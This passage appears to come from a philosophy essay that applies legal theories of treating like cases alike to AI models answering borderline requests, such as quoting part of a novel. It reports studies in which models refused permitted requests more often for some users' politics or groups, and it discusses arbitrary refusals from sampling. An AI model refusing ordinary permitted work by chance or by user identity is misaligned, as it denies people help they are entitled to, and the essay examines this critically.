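Schauer's example is US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, a case about contraception, but later accepted it as binding and applied it to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. Contraception and abortion differ, so in Schauer's view Stewart ascribed a likeness to the two cases rather than discovering one. Treating different cases as alike makes decisions more stable and predictable, and it restrains judges who would otherwise each follow their own views. Similarly, a pass/fail exam gives the same mark to the best script and the one that barely passes.

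A company could likewise tell its model to treat any three hundred words of a novel as a substantial part. The model would then treat a page that names the murderer the same as a page about the weather. The difference between those pages matters to the novelist, but users would know where the limit was. On Schauer's account, the useful question is what the company gains by treating the pages alike, and it is a mistake to look for a hidden fact about whether they really are alike.

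His remark that identical questions are rare may apply less to AI models than to courts, because two users can type exactly the same sentence, whereas no two lawsuits have the same facts.

### Thomsen's definition of equal treatment

The maxim combines two questions, when cases are alike and when treatments are alike, and *Concept, Principle, and Norm* answers them separately. Thomsen considers three ways cases could be alike and chooses the last: they might share the properties that matter, the reasons for acting one way or another, or the set of permissible actions. A request for a whole novel and a request for a poison recipe have little in common, and the reasons for refusing them are different. But if refusal is the only permissible answer to both, it would be absurd to demand different treatment because the reasons differ.

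Under this definition, two requests can also stop being alike even if their wording stays the same. Thomsen says that if a legislature amends the law between two trials, a court that follows the law each time hasn't treated the defendants unequally. The same would be true of Ruth and Daniel if the company rewrote its copyright rule between her request and his.

For treatments, Thomsen sets two conditions. A court treats two cases alike if and only if

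1. it performs the same action in both, and
2. performing that action does not require it to distinguish on the basis of a property that the two cases do not share.

Without the second condition, almost any discrimination would meet the standard. A court that gave people longer sentences because of who their parents were could say it applied one procedure to everybody, since it checked everybody's parentage. A company could likewise say that it runs every request through the same model. The second condition rules out that defence if the model refuses more often when the surname is foreign.

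The definition is less decisive about noise, because the answer depends on how the model's action is described. If the action is "refuse", the model treated Daniel differently from Ruth, but if it is "draw a reply at random from the model's probabilities", the model did the same thing to both and didn't distinguish between them on any basis. Thomsen was writing about courts, which don't ordinarily choose sentences at random, and so didn't need to say which description is right.

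Thomsen then states the principle itself as a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that counts for something but that other reasons can outweigh. The fact that a court has treated like cases in a certain way gives it some reason to treat the next one that way too. (Thomsen formulates the principle in order to assess it, and goes on to argue against it.)

### Two identical requests

Westen's charge is easiest to test when Ruth and Daniel type the same words under the same settings and rule, and the model has no information about either of them. The test then doesn't require a theory of which similarities matter.

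Westen is right about clear cases. If the rule requires the model to help, refusing Daniel breaks the rule, and comparing him with Ruth adds nothing. But suppose three hundred words is a borderline amount, and the rule permits the model either to help or to refuse. Because the rule permits either answer to each request, it permits the model to help both people, neither of them, or only one. The like-cases principle counts against helping only one. It therefore adds something to the rule in exactly the cases the rule doesn't settle.

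Westen could reply that this is just another rule: "give each user whatever you gave the last one who asked for the same thing". Perhaps it is, but nobody could apply it to Daniel without knowing what Ruth was given. When people demand equal treatment, they ordinarily mean that one person's treatment should depend on another's in this way.

In 1997, Peters agreed with Westen that "equals are entitled to equal treatment" is a tautology, but identified a version that isn't. In this version, the fact that one person received a treatment is itself a reason to give it to another person in an identical situation. This claim is substantive, so it could be false, and Ruth's good luck may give the model no reason to help Daniel.

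Thomsen reports that Peters also saw a problem for decision-makers who have already been inconsistent. Suppose a thousand people have sent the model this request, and it helped 100 and refused 900. Daniel's case is like all of theirs, so whatever the model does, it will treat him differently from some of them. Thomsen's solution is to let the strength of the reason depend on the proportions. With 900 refusals in a thousand, the principle favours refusing Daniel too, and with 500 the reasons cancel out.

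Oddly, this means Daniel's complaint is strongest when refusals are rare. If Ruth was one of the hundred users the model happened to help, the principle gives him little support, because the model refused him, as it refused nearly everyone.

### From one sentence to the whole book

Suppose a queue of users ask a model for the opening of a 90,000-word novel. The first asks for one sentence, the second for two, and so on until the last asks for the whole book. At 15 words to a sentence, that makes 6,000 people. The model should clearly help the first and refuse the last. But each request is only one sentence longer than the one before, and it's hard to believe that a single sentence could justify helping one person and refusing the next. Any two neighbours in the queue therefore seem to be like cases.

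Suppose users queue to ask a model for text from a novel. The first wants one sentence, each later user wants one sentence more, and the last wants the whole novel. If the model must treat every pair of neighbours alike, helping the first user commits it to helping the second, then the third, and eventually the last. Refusing the last user commits it to refusing everyone ahead, including the person who wants a single sentence. The model can therefore only help everybody or refuse everybody. Under any policy that helps the first user and refuses the last, somebody is the first to be refused, and the person just ahead got help with a request one sentence shorter.

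The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox, but theories of vagueness help less in resolving it. A philosopher can deny that there is an exact length at which a passage becomes substantial, but the model still has to answer all 6,000 users in the queue, so there must be a first user it refuses.

The problem arises because getting the same answer is transitive and being nearly alike is not. If the model gives A and B the same answer, and B and C the same answer, then A and C also get the same answer. But many small differences can add up to a large one, so A and C may not be nearly alike even if each is nearly like B. A principle that requires the same treatment for nearly alike requests will therefore always be open to a chain of this kind.

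Thomsen's definition avoids the chain because having exactly the same permissible actions is a transitive relation, but it creates another problem that is nearly as awkward. Suppose requests for 5 to 200 sentences are all borderline, and the model may help, help in part or refuse each time. By Thomsen's test these requests are all alike, so the model has a reason to answer them all in the same way, even though one user wants forty times as much text as another. The model would also have to change its answer at the edge of the borderline region, and as Russell pointed out, nobody can say exactly where that edge is.

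Since the reason is only *pro tanto*, a company may let something else outweigh it. It could follow Schauer's advice and set a limit of 20 sentences. That rule would make a user who asks for the twentieth sentence unlike one who asks for the twenty-first. Nothing about novels makes the twenty-first sentence special, but the user who asks for it can at least see which rule he broke.

For quotations, the model could soften the cutoff by giving everyone up to 20 sentences. A user who asks for 21 would then get 20 and a summary of the rest, which is almost the same answer as a user who asks for 20 gets. This works only because a passage can be cut short. It also replaces "the same treatment for like cases" with "similar treatment for similar cases", an idea that researchers in machine-learning fairness have made precise with measures of distance between people. Where the model can only answer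 in full or not at all, some users will still be refused even though their requests are almost the same as ones it answers.

A chain of similar requests becomes a practical problem when a single user asks for a chapter one sentence at a time. Each request looks like the one before, so a model that must treat them alike will eventually supply the whole chapter. To prevent this, the model has to treat the amount of text it has already supplied as a relevant difference. One user's request for a two-hundredth sentence is then unlike another user's request for a first, even if the two requests have the same form.

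### Johnson and Jordan's formal analysis

In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) put the maxim into formal terms. They report that it directly implies Aristotle's principle of proportion and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which Schauer describes as a kind of coherence among particular decisions. They reject the charge that the maxim is vacuous because a tautology could not yield either principle.

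They find that the principle of treating like cases alike settles far more cases than we would want, and in ways most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. They conclude that it is unclear what place the principle should have in political philosophy or jurisprudence.

Aristotle's proportion shows how a principle of equality can determine too much. Once a partner of known merit has received 20 coins, the proportion fixes the share of every other partner whose merit is known, regardless of need, promises or changes of mind. Similarly, in the queue of 6,000 users, one decision about a single sentence determined the decisions for the other 5,999.

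*Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (Johnson 2018), an earlier working paper, was harsher on the maxim. It examined definitions from Aristotle, Hart, Rawls and Dworkin and called the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious" as a theoretical principle, though it allowed that following the maxim might serve other values in practice. The 2025 article no longer treats the maxim as useless, but both versions give a reason not to apply it without limits. Johnson and Jordan open the 2025 article by quoting the American jurist Karl Llewellyn's remark that justice everywhere demands like treatment: "Why, I do not know; the fact is given."

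### Features that should not count

The copyright rule at least mentions how much text a user wants, but models also respond to features that have no obvious place in any rule. Researchers usually look for these by changing one feature of a request and holding the rest fixed.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) ran an early experiment on GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, they sent the model more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short biography of an invented user. ChatGPT had written the biographies, five for each age group, gender, ethnicity, political leaning and American football team. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for at least one of 22 trial users but not for all of them, so the requests were close to borderline cases.

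The user's politics made the largest reported difference. The model refused requests for a conservative argument or policy 44 per cent of the time for conservative users and 76 per cent for liberal ones. It refused liberal requests 68 per cent of the time for conservatives and 40 per cent for liberals. It also seemed to infer users' politics from football, treating fans of a team more like conservatives if the team's real supporters leaned Republican, with a correlation of 0.42.

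Women, younger users and Asian Americans were also refused more often when they asked for illegal or censored information, but that finding is less certain. Refusals of these requests differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so some of the apparent effect of identity may come from how ChatGPT worded the biographies. Refusals of political requests showed no such difference.

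In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) varied the people a request was about instead of the person asking. They inserted each of 41 groups into 800 templates for abusive requests, such as one for an essay on why members of some group don't deserve good jobs, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. The target's gender made a significant difference in every model except GPT-4o.

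A model ought to refuse every request in this study, so none of them is borderline. Whether the target group should count depends on the rule. If the rule forbids demeaning any group, an essay against the French and an essay against Mexicans are alike, and the gap in how models respond to them is a systematic difference. If the rule forbids "harmful" text, a company might argue that abuse does more harm to people who already suffer more of it. That argument could justify taking extra care over some groups, but it wouldn't justify writing the essay against the French.

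A user's stated identity may not affect refusals when the request is harmless. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and an older version of GPT-4 on 30 career-advice questions. Each question was asked with eight different introductions, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", and each model answered each combination once, at a low temperature. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged its advice more for younger men, and the emotional tone of Llama's answers varied with identity. The lack of refusals is weak evidence about boundary decisions, since nobody would expect a model to refuse a question about promotion. The study does suggest that two users can both get help while one gets more hedged advice than the other.

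The way a user reaches the model may also matter. Developers usually connect their software to a model through an API, while most people type into a web page. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues submitted 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes in October 2025. GPT-4o, one of their judges, classed 18 per cent of each model's web answers as moderated, against 9 per cent of Gemini's API answers and 13 per cent of GPT-5's.

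These gaps amount to nine and five items in a hundred. With only one answer per item and route, chance could easily explain the smaller gap and might also explain the larger. A separate program trained to detect censored answers showed a much wider gap, 82 per cent for the web against 58 per cent for the API, but it labelled 70 per cent of all answers as moderated, which suggests a very low threshold. The human and AI judges also often disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human verdict on which GPT-5 answer was more moderated only 14 per cent of the time. The direction of the difference is therefore more credible than its size.

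A company might have a good reason to be stricter on the web, where children and casual users are more likely to be. Ruth's API request and Daniel's browser request would then be unlike cases. But according to Lipphardt and colleagues, neither company discloses such a policy, so users can't tell whether the difference comes from a rule or an accident of engineering.

### When context makes cases unlike

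An AI system can be right to respond differently to two users because of who they are. In Thomsen's example, premeditation justified a longer sentence and parentage didn't, because only premeditation changes what the court ought to do. The same test works for what users say about themselves. A nurse who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous needs the answer to protect patients, and that bears on whether giving it is harmful. Her profession can therefore make her request unlike a stranger's, but it would make no difference if she asked for the opening of a novel.

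A teacher who wants the same opening for a lesson is a harder case. Many countries' copyright laws make some allowance for teaching, but a rule worded only in terms of a "substantial" part leaves that out. Whether she and Daniel are alike depends on whether the company wants its model to apply the rule's wording or its purpose, which is Fuller's question about the truck in the park. Age can also matter. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, one group of invented users was aged 13 to 17, and a model may have good reason to refuse them things it would tell an adult, though that couldn't explain a difference in how it treats users of 40 and 60.

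The model usually cannot check what users say about themselves. Anyone can type "I am a nurse", including someone who was just refused and is trying again. How much weight the claim deserves presumably depends on how likely it is to be true and how much harm the answer would do if it were false. A false claim to be a teacher does a publisher very little harm, whereas a false claim to be a virologist might lead to much greater harm.

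Users who leave out a relevant fact create the opposite problem. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are both teachers, but only Ruth says so, and the model helps her and refuses him. Thomsen notes that the principle has an objective version, which applies when the cases really are alike, and a subjective one, which applies when the decision-maker believes they are. The model violated the objective version by treating two like cases differently, but it didn't violate the subjective one, because it didn't know that Daniel was a teacher. It could, however, have asked him what he wanted the passage for.

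## Does arbitrary variation wrong the user who is refused?

Suppose Ruth and Daniel typed the same words, and Daniel, who was refused, finds out that Ruth got the passage. He asks the company why. The company can't say that its rule required the refusal, because three hundred words is a borderline amount and the rule permits either answer. It can't easily say that quoting the passage would have done the novelist too much harm, since the model quoted the same passage to Ruth. It also can't say that only one of them could have the text, as it could with the last seat on a train, because giving it to Ruth left just as much for Daniel. The only true answer seems to be that he was refused by chance, and he may well doubt that this is a reason.

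Daniel has a comparative complaint, which rests on how the model treated someone else rather than on what it owed him regardless. People can easily confuse this with a stronger kind of complaint. Suppose the model also refuses Miriam, who wants a single sentence of the novel for a birthday card. One sentence is clearly not a substantial part, so the model has misapplied the rule and should have given Miriam her sentence however it treated anyone else. If she learns that ten other users got it, that is good evidence of a mistake, but the refusal would be a mistake even if nobody else had ever asked. Daniel would have no complaint in that case.

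The model could put things right for Miriam only by giving her the sentence. But Daniel's complaint, strictly speaking, would also have been avoided if the model had refused Ruth, and that would be an odd thing for him to want. So it is fair to ask whether Ruth's good luck gives anyone a reason to help him.

### Marmor on decisions that reasons do not settle

Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, asks this question about courts and begins by setting aside cases like Miriam's. If the reasons that apply to two similar cases determine both results, a court that follows those reasons will decide both the same way without any further principle, and Westen would have agreed. But sometimes the reasons support more than one result equally well. Marmor asks whether a court should then repeat its earlier decision just because the new case is similar.

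Marmor gives three examples. In the first, a court sends an armed robber to prison for ten years, though no reason favours ten years over eight or twelve. A second robber, alike in every relevant respect, then comes up for sentencing. If he got twelve years, he couldn't call the sentence disproportionate, because anything from eight to twelve is proportionate, but he would certainly care about the extra two years. In the second example, a court must choose between an option that does more for economic efficiency and one that does more for the environment. Marmor supposes that the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

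His third example is the word "dishonest". A teacher may encourage a troubled student by slightly exaggerating his achievements. At some point the exaggeration becomes dishonest, but nobody can identify that point, and a court can't decide a case close to it by asking what honesty requires. A model applying the word "substantial" is in the same position. Marmor chose a moral word to show that even morally significant decisions need not be alike. He thinks many borderline decisions about non-moral words are arbitrary choices, like the choice between ten years and twelve.

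A court could try to avoid the problem by treating every doubtful case as outside the rule. Criminal courts do something like this when they refuse to convict unless an act is well within the definition of the offence. A model that did the same would quote anything not clearly substantial, so both Ruth and Daniel would get the passage. Marmor calls the criminal rule a noble attempt but doubts that it can work everywhere. Other areas of law rarely use it, and even with a generous margin, it is still vague where the doubtful cases begin. Russell raised the same difficulty about the penumbra.

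If the reasons leave both results open, two different decisions don't show that either was wrong. They also don't show that the court was incoherent, since in Marmor's view coherence requires a court to apply its reasons consistently, and here the reasons didn't settle the matter. The company could likewise tell Daniel that it made no mistake in his case or Ruth's.

### Marmor's two grounds for uniformity

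Marmor finds two possible grounds for giving the second robber ten years as well. One is that justice must be seen to be done. If judges are free to ignore earlier sentences, a robber who gets twelve years can reasonably suspect prejudice. A uniform practice would help remove that suspicion. It would also show publicly that the law treats people as equals, which Marmor thinks has some value even where there is no other reason for equality.

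Marmor thinks worries about the appearance of prejudice give only weak support to a rule of uniformity. Such worries usually give way to other concerns, and reducing judges' discretion to address them takes away part of what we want judges for. Published reasons and a right of appeal might reassure people better. The rule would also do little to stop a prejudiced judge, since she could nearly always find some difference between the case in front of her and earlier ones. Marmor allows that perhaps no precaution is too much where a particular prejudice is widespread. The legal scholar Scott Altman suggested to him that appearances matter more when the stakes are higher, but Marmor wasn't sure what to make of that.

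Daniel could also reasonably suspect prejudice, since Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 refused invented users at different rates depending on their politics. Getting the same answer as Ruth to the same words wouldn't remove his doubt, because a model that always gives the same answer to identical text can still answer differently when the text includes a surname. Testing the model for bias would tell him more.

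The other ground is that people rely on earlier decisions, and it would be wrong to frustrate their expectations. Marmor suggests that this may be a much stronger argument, but it is somewhat circular. Only legitimate expectations deserve protection, and their legitimacy depends partly on existing practice. Where courts don't follow precedent, for example, nobody is entitled to expect that they will. One could reply that courts should encourage the expectation because predictable law is useful, but Marmor answers that it is useful only in some areas. People should be able to calculate their taxes in advance, but there is no similar reason to let a would-be robber calculate whether he will serve ten years or twelve. Marmor writes that "fairness should not be a concern either" as long as the sentence stays within the permissible range.

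Users of an AI model are more like taxpayers than robbers in this respect. Asking for a page of a novel isn't wrong, and a teacher who got one on Monday may have planned Tuesday's lesson assuming her pupils could get it too. But the circularity is still a problem for her. Unless the company has published something suggesting that its model's answers will repeat, she has only her own experience to go on, and anyone who has asked a chatbot the same question twice knows that the answers can differ.

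Marmor also thinks predictability has drawbacks. It can take decades to learn how a judicial decision affects society. If courts decide similar cases differently, people can compare the results, as long as someone is monitoring them. Different populations may also prefer different mixes of efficiency and environmental protection, even if neither mix is better. Courts that are free to differ can respond to those preferences.

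These are reasonable arguments for letting courts differ, but they hardly apply to sampling. Ruth got the passage, but not because people like her care more about quotation. Random variation isn't much of an experiment either, unless the company records which users it helped and what happened afterwards. Marmor's case against uniformity relies on what courts can do with their freedom to differ, and a system that varies at random doesn't use that freedom for anything. Daniel's argument for like treatment may be as weak as the robber's, but there are fewer reasons to reject it.

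Marmor does identify one situation in which coherence supports like treatment. Suppose courts have held that a company's exemption from liability in a standard-form contract must be reasonable, because the customer has little bargaining power. A court must later decide whether to limit the damages that such a contract fixes in advance. The earlier reason doesn't strictly cover this question, but protecting the weaker party again would fit the earlier rulings better than the alternatives. This kind of argument needs more than one or two rulings, since with a little ingenuity one can fit any two consistent decisions into some coherent scheme. It needs a larger set that points in the same direction. A model that refuses half of all requests for three hundred words hasn't produced such a set, so Daniel could not appeal to coherence either.

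Marmor concedes that his conclusions are "very inconclusive", and he suggests that the question may not have a conclusive answer.

### Perry's strong and weak principles

Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, makes a more confident case. He asks why a court should follow its own earlier decision when it now believes that decision was wrong. In 2016, the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that restricted access to abortion. Four years later it struck down a nearly identical Louisiana law, although most of the justices thought the first decision had been a mistake. Many people would say that fairness required the same result, and Perry distinguishes two principles they might have in mind.

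According to the strong principle, if you treat one case in some way, it is fair to treat a like case the same way and unfair to treat it differently. Perry rejects this because it would make mistakes self-justifying. If a court has executed one innocent defendant, that doesn't make it fair to execute another. The first execution gives no reason at all for the second, not even a *pro tanto* reason of fairness that the defendant's innocence outweighs. Even a weak reason could lead a court to repeat an error in close cases, where the arguments for the right decision are only slightly better than the arguments for the wrong one.

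The same objection applies to AI models. If a model once gave someone an entire novel by mistake, the strong principle would give every later user some claim to a free copy. Peters, in *Foolish Consistency*, worries that such errors accumulate, since a court that follows one wrong decision has made two, and soon has a whole line of them. He quotes Thomas Hobbes on judges who err: "No mans error becomes his own Law; nor obliges him to persist in it."

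A defender could limit the strong principle to cases in which the first person did better than they should have. A windfall would then set a precedent, but an unjust execution would not. Perry thinks this version may be sound, but says it is no use in most civil cases, where one party's windfall is the other party's loss. A similar problem can arise with chatbots. Although a conversation with a chatbot has no opposing party, somebody outside it often stands to lose. If Ruth got the whole novel by mistake, giving Daniel a copy too would mean a second loss for the novelist.

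Perry accepts only a weak principle, that if you treat one case correctly, it is fair to treat a like case the same way and unfair to treat it differently. He imagines two people who commit the same offence, for which the only correct sentence is four months. One gets four months and the other gets three. Perry thinks the one who got four months has a fairness complaint even though his sentence was correct.

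### Following the earlier answer at 50:50

The weak principle seems redundant. If the earlier decision was correct, the court already has reason enough to repeat it, and if it was wrong, the principle doesn't apply. Perry replies that the court may not know whether the earlier decision was correct. Suppose one of two closed boxes contains $100, and you may keep the contents of whichever you choose. Someone offers you an extra $50 if you choose the right-hand box and the money is in it. If you could look inside, the bonus wouldn't affect your choice. Since you can't, the right-hand box is worth $75 on average and the left-hand box $50, so you should take the right-hand one.

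Fairness is like the bonus. Let C be the value of a correct decision and F the additional value of a fair one. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the earlier decision was correct and $q_2$ the probability that the court's present view is. If the court departs from the earlier decision, it can at best be correct. If it follows the earlier decision, and that decision was correct, it will be both correct and fair. It should therefore follow the earlier decision when

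$$q_1(C + F) > q_2 C$$

Perry argues that the two probabilities are usually equal over a short period. Seven of the eight judges who heard the Texas case also heard the Louisiana one, the Court deliberated for seventeen weeks each time, and the facts matched in every relevant respect. If the court is no more reliable now than it was then, the condition reduces to F > 0, so fairness breaks the tie.

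Two runs of one model on one request match even more closely than those two courts, because they use the same parameters and the same text. Suppose that Ruth has the passage, that the model is now inclined to refuse Daniel, and that each answer is equally likely to be right. Suppose also that a correct answer is worth 10, and that fairness adds 2 if helping is correct. Helping Daniel is then worth 0.5 × 12, or 6, and refusing him is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5. The numbers are invented, but at these odds any positive value for fairness makes helping worth more than refusing.

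Perry adds that we don't need to be convinced of the weak principle. Suppose it has only a one in a thousand chance of being true. Following the earlier answer is still the dominant option, because it is better than departing from it if the principle is true and no worse if the principle is false. In Daniel's example, the expected advantage of helping him shrinks from 1 to 0.001 but stays positive.

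An advantage that small is easy to outweigh. Perry assumes that correctness and fairness are the only relevant reasons, but Marmor's list includes others, such as flexibility. Even the cost to a company of looking up how its model answered Ruth would probably exceed 0.001. Dominance also disappears if a contrary principle might be true, for instance that repeating a mistake is unfair as well as incorrect. Perry finds that principle counterintuitive, since someone who gets the same undeserved benefit as an earlier person has nothing to complain about. Perry may be right, but if a one in a thousand chance of being true is enough to bring in the weak principle, the same chance is enough for the contrary principle to cancel it.

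The 50:50 odds also depend on knowing nothing about the model except its two answers. If the model usually gets such requests right and refuses this one only one time in fifty, Daniel's refusal is more likely to be the error than Ruth's help, and the argument for helping him gets stronger. If it helps only one time in fifty, Ruth's answer was probably the error. If her answer had a 10 per cent chance of being right and refusal had a 90 per cent chance, fairness would have to be worth more than eight times as much as correctness before the model should follow the earlier answer.

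The problem Peters saw for decision-makers with a mixed record also arises here. If the model has helped Ruth but refused someone else who asked for the same passage, the fairness bonus applies to either answer to Daniel, so it no longer breaks the tie. Courts try to avoid this by keeping one line of precedent, but a popular model will normally have a mixed record on a borderline request within minutes.

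### Whether a borderline case has a right answer

Perry and Marmor mostly have different cases in mind. In Perry's typical case, there is one right answer, but nobody is certain what it is. An epistemicist would see Daniel's request that way. If the hidden cutoff for "substantial" is 311 words, the model should have helped both Daniel and Ruth, and Daniel has the same complaint as Miriam, though he could never prove it. If the cutoff is 290, the model should have refused them both, and under the weak principle, its mistake in helping Ruth gives Daniel no claim.

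So if borderline cases have hidden right answers, the comparison adds less than it first seemed to. Perry's argument still gives a decision-maker who doesn't know the answer a reason to repeat the earlier decision. But under that argument, refusing Daniel was unfair only if it was also incorrect. Peters similarly thinks we object to inconsistent court decisions because at least one of them was unjust in itself, so he sees no inherent value in consistency that could compete with justice.

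Neither Peters's explanation nor the epistemicist's works if both answers were acceptable. Marmor has this situation in mind, and Perry covers it too. Perry says that when there are several correct decisions, a court may correctly choose any of them, but only following its earlier one is also fair. Helping Daniel would then be worth 12 and refusing him 10. The advantage of following Ruth's answer is twice what it was at 50:50, because her answer is now certain to have been correct.

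Perry and Marmor therefore disagree about the case that matters most to Daniel. Perry thinks departing from one acceptable decision to reach another is unfair in itself. Marmor thinks appearances and expectations give some reason to avoid it but denies that it raises a real issue of justice.

Perry's example does little to support his wider claim. Four months was the only correct sentence, so the person who got three benefited from a mistake. He would need a case in which both sentences were permissible, such as the robbers who get ten and twelve years. Marmor discusses that case and concludes that fairness isn't a concern.

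He may be too quick to dismiss the complaint. The second robber is asking why he should serve two years more than a man who did the same thing. Twelve years would have been acceptable if the first robber had never existed, but that doesn't answer him, because ten would have been acceptable too. Any unfairness here is probably greater when more is at stake. Losing two years to prison for no reason is much worse than losing a page of a novel, so even a reader who sides with the robber could think Daniel has only a slight complaint.

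### Creel and Hellman on isolated decisions

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that he has even that. They consider employers and lenders who use software to choose between applicants, and they argue that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody. Their examples of arbitrary criteria include a manager who will interview only people with purple shoelaces. (They do object when many employers share the same arbitrary tool, since it can then shut someone out of a whole field.)

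Creel and Hellman reach this conclusion by asking what people mean when they call a decision arbitrary. One possible meaning is that the decision was unpredictable. Creel and Hellman doubt that anyone has a general right to predictable treatment, though an employer who advertises criteria may create a claim by leading people to rely on them. They are unsure even about that. An employer might interview three candidates who have all the qualifications she advertised, realize that she had misunderstood what the job requires, and hire someone quite different. She wouldn't seem to have wronged the three.

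"Arbitrary" could also mean unreasonable. An employer might have a duty to choose in a way that benefits society or the applicant, but if she breaks that duty, the wrong is that she neglected those interests, not that she was arbitrary. According to Creel and Hellman, the only remaining complaint is that her method serves her own aims badly. They find this complaint odd coming from an applicant, because it implies that the employer owes the people she affects a duty "to do what seems reasonably likely to be good for" herself. An inefficient hiring process is unfortunate, but it does not wrong the people it excludes.

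Daniel might likewise tell the company that random refusals help neither its users nor the publishers it wants to protect. He could well be right, but he would be giving business advice. If Creel and Hellman are right about jobs and loans, it is hard to see how Daniel could have a grievance over being refused three hundred words of fiction.

Creel and Hellman then ask whether the like-cases principle gives people a better complaint. On one reading, the principle requires someone with a selection rule to apply it consistently, so an employer may not use her software for some applicants and ignore it for others. They think this is unlikely to be a problem with algorithms. On a second reading, the rule itself must treat people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter to its purpose. Suppose a company wants the best widget makers, and its software picks Jane but rejects Joe, who is just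 as skilled. The software has failed to treat like cases alike, but only because it is worse at finding skilled workers than it could be. Joe's complaint is then the one about inefficiency, which they have already dismissed.

The second reading covers cases where a model helps users who write "quote" and refuses those who write "reproduce". For Creel and Hellman, such a model is a poor tool for carrying out the company's policy, but the users it refuses have no moral complaint. The case would be different if the model used surnames as a proxy for race. They hold that a decision based on race wrongs the applicant because race is a bad reason, and the decision would be just as wrong if the proxy were accurate and therefore not arbitrary.

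They limit their conclusion to fields with no specific criteria for decisions, and they mention criminal justice as a setting where other rights can make arbitrariness matter. An employer may want almost anything from her staff, but the model that refused Daniel was applying a written rule. He could argue that this makes his case more like sentencing than hiring, though he has far less at stake than a defendant.

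### Applying the argument to a model that samples

When two people make identical requests and only one is refused, the first reading applies, because the complaint is that the model applied one rule differently to each of them. Creel and Hellman can set that reading aside only because they think an algorithm "will produce the same result when run on the same inputs". That is a fair description of much loan-scoring software, but it is false of a language model that samples its words. It is not strictly true even at temperature zero, where a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt about Richard Feynman.

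They anticipate part of this. If an algorithm includes some randomness, they say, its decisions are still reproducible "at a higher level of abstraction". For Ruth and Daniel, this would mean that the model applied the rule "refuse with probability p" to both, so they had the same chance of being refused even though they got different answers. Thomsen's definition of equal treatment allows the same defence.

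Creel and Hellman say that if an employer sometimes overrides her software, we should describe her procedure as the software plus the person who decides when to ignore it. There must be a limit to this kind of redescription, because it can make any procedure look consistent. By the same reasoning, a judge who sentences on a whim consistently applies the rule "give whatever sentence the judge feels like giving". Hart's requirement that officials apply the law without caprice would then exclude nothing.

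The more abstract rule plausibly counts only if somebody actually adopted it. If a company decided to quote three hundred words to half of those who ask, chosen by lot, its model would be applying the company's rule when it refused Daniel. Creel and Hellman point out that someone who decides by lottery may have a reason, such as a belief that lotteries are fair. But companies sample because it makes text more varied. That is a reason to let chance decide whether an apology begins with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", but not whether Daniel gets an apology or the passage. No one at the company decided that half of such users should be refused. The appeal to a more abstract rule therefore works better for a deliberate lottery than for ordinary sampling.

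If that is right, the model applied the rule inconsistently, but that doesn't mean it wronged Daniel. Creel and Hellman didn't need to say whether inconsistent application wrongs anyone, because they assumed that algorithms would avoid it. They could still argue that Daniel had no right to the passage and that an accident in the software doesn't give him one. To answer them, he would need an independent reason to think that fairness matters even when either result would be acceptable, which brings him back to the dispute between Perry and Marmor.

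Other writers are more troubled by arbitrary decisions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) calls them deeply concerning when they have direct and lasting effects on people's lives, which Daniel's refusal probably doesn't. Gomez and colleagues raise a problem that doesn't depend on the stakes for any one user. When a platform can't distinguish correct decisions from errors and arbitrary ones, it may fail to notice that it is restricting too much or too little. A refusal like Miriam's would be hard to find in a log full of refusals like Daniel's. Arbitrary variation could therefore harm Miriam, who had a right to her sentence, even if it doesn't wrong Daniel.

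### Refusing everyone

A company could also remove Daniel's complaint by refusing everybody. Suppose a thousand users ask for the passage and the refusal probability is 0.1, so the model helps about 900 and refuses about 100. If the company made the model refuse all of them, the discordance would fall from 0.18 to zero, but about 900 people would lose the passage and the others would gain nothing.

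This is the levelling-down objection, which philosophers often raise against equality as a goal in itself. In *Against Consistency as a Ground of Review*, Foran (2020) applies it to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. He accepts that justice requires similar treatment for people in similar situations, but he objects to pursuing equal treatment purely for its own sake, because it can be achieved by making some people worse off without helping anyone.

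Daniel could reply that refusing everyone would be better in one respect but much worse overall. This is consistent with treating the like-cases principle as a *pro tanto* reason. Critics doubt that it would be better even in that respect, since it would be better for nobody. Daniel would be spared knowing that others did better than he did, but he might never have known that anyway.

The objection has less force when the earlier user has already received help. Ruth has read the passage and the company can't take it back, so the only way to treat Daniel like her is to help him too. But if Daniel asked first and was refused, following the earlier answer means refusing Ruth. Perry's tiebreaker works the same way in either order, so at 50:50 the company would refuse her under it, although Daniel would be no better off. The company could avoid that by helping Ruth and then offering Daniel the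 passage, which is easier for a chat service than reopening a case is for a court.

Foran says that the principle presupposes the moral equality of persons, and that without such equality nobody could intelligibly demand a justification for treating people differently. Daniel can therefore also be understood as asking the company to justify treating him differently from Ruth, which it can't do. If the company refused everyone, there would be no difference to justify. But all thousand users could then ask why they can't have a passage that the rule allows the model to quote, and consistency would not be a good enough answer.

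## Does a duty of courts bind AI companies and their models?

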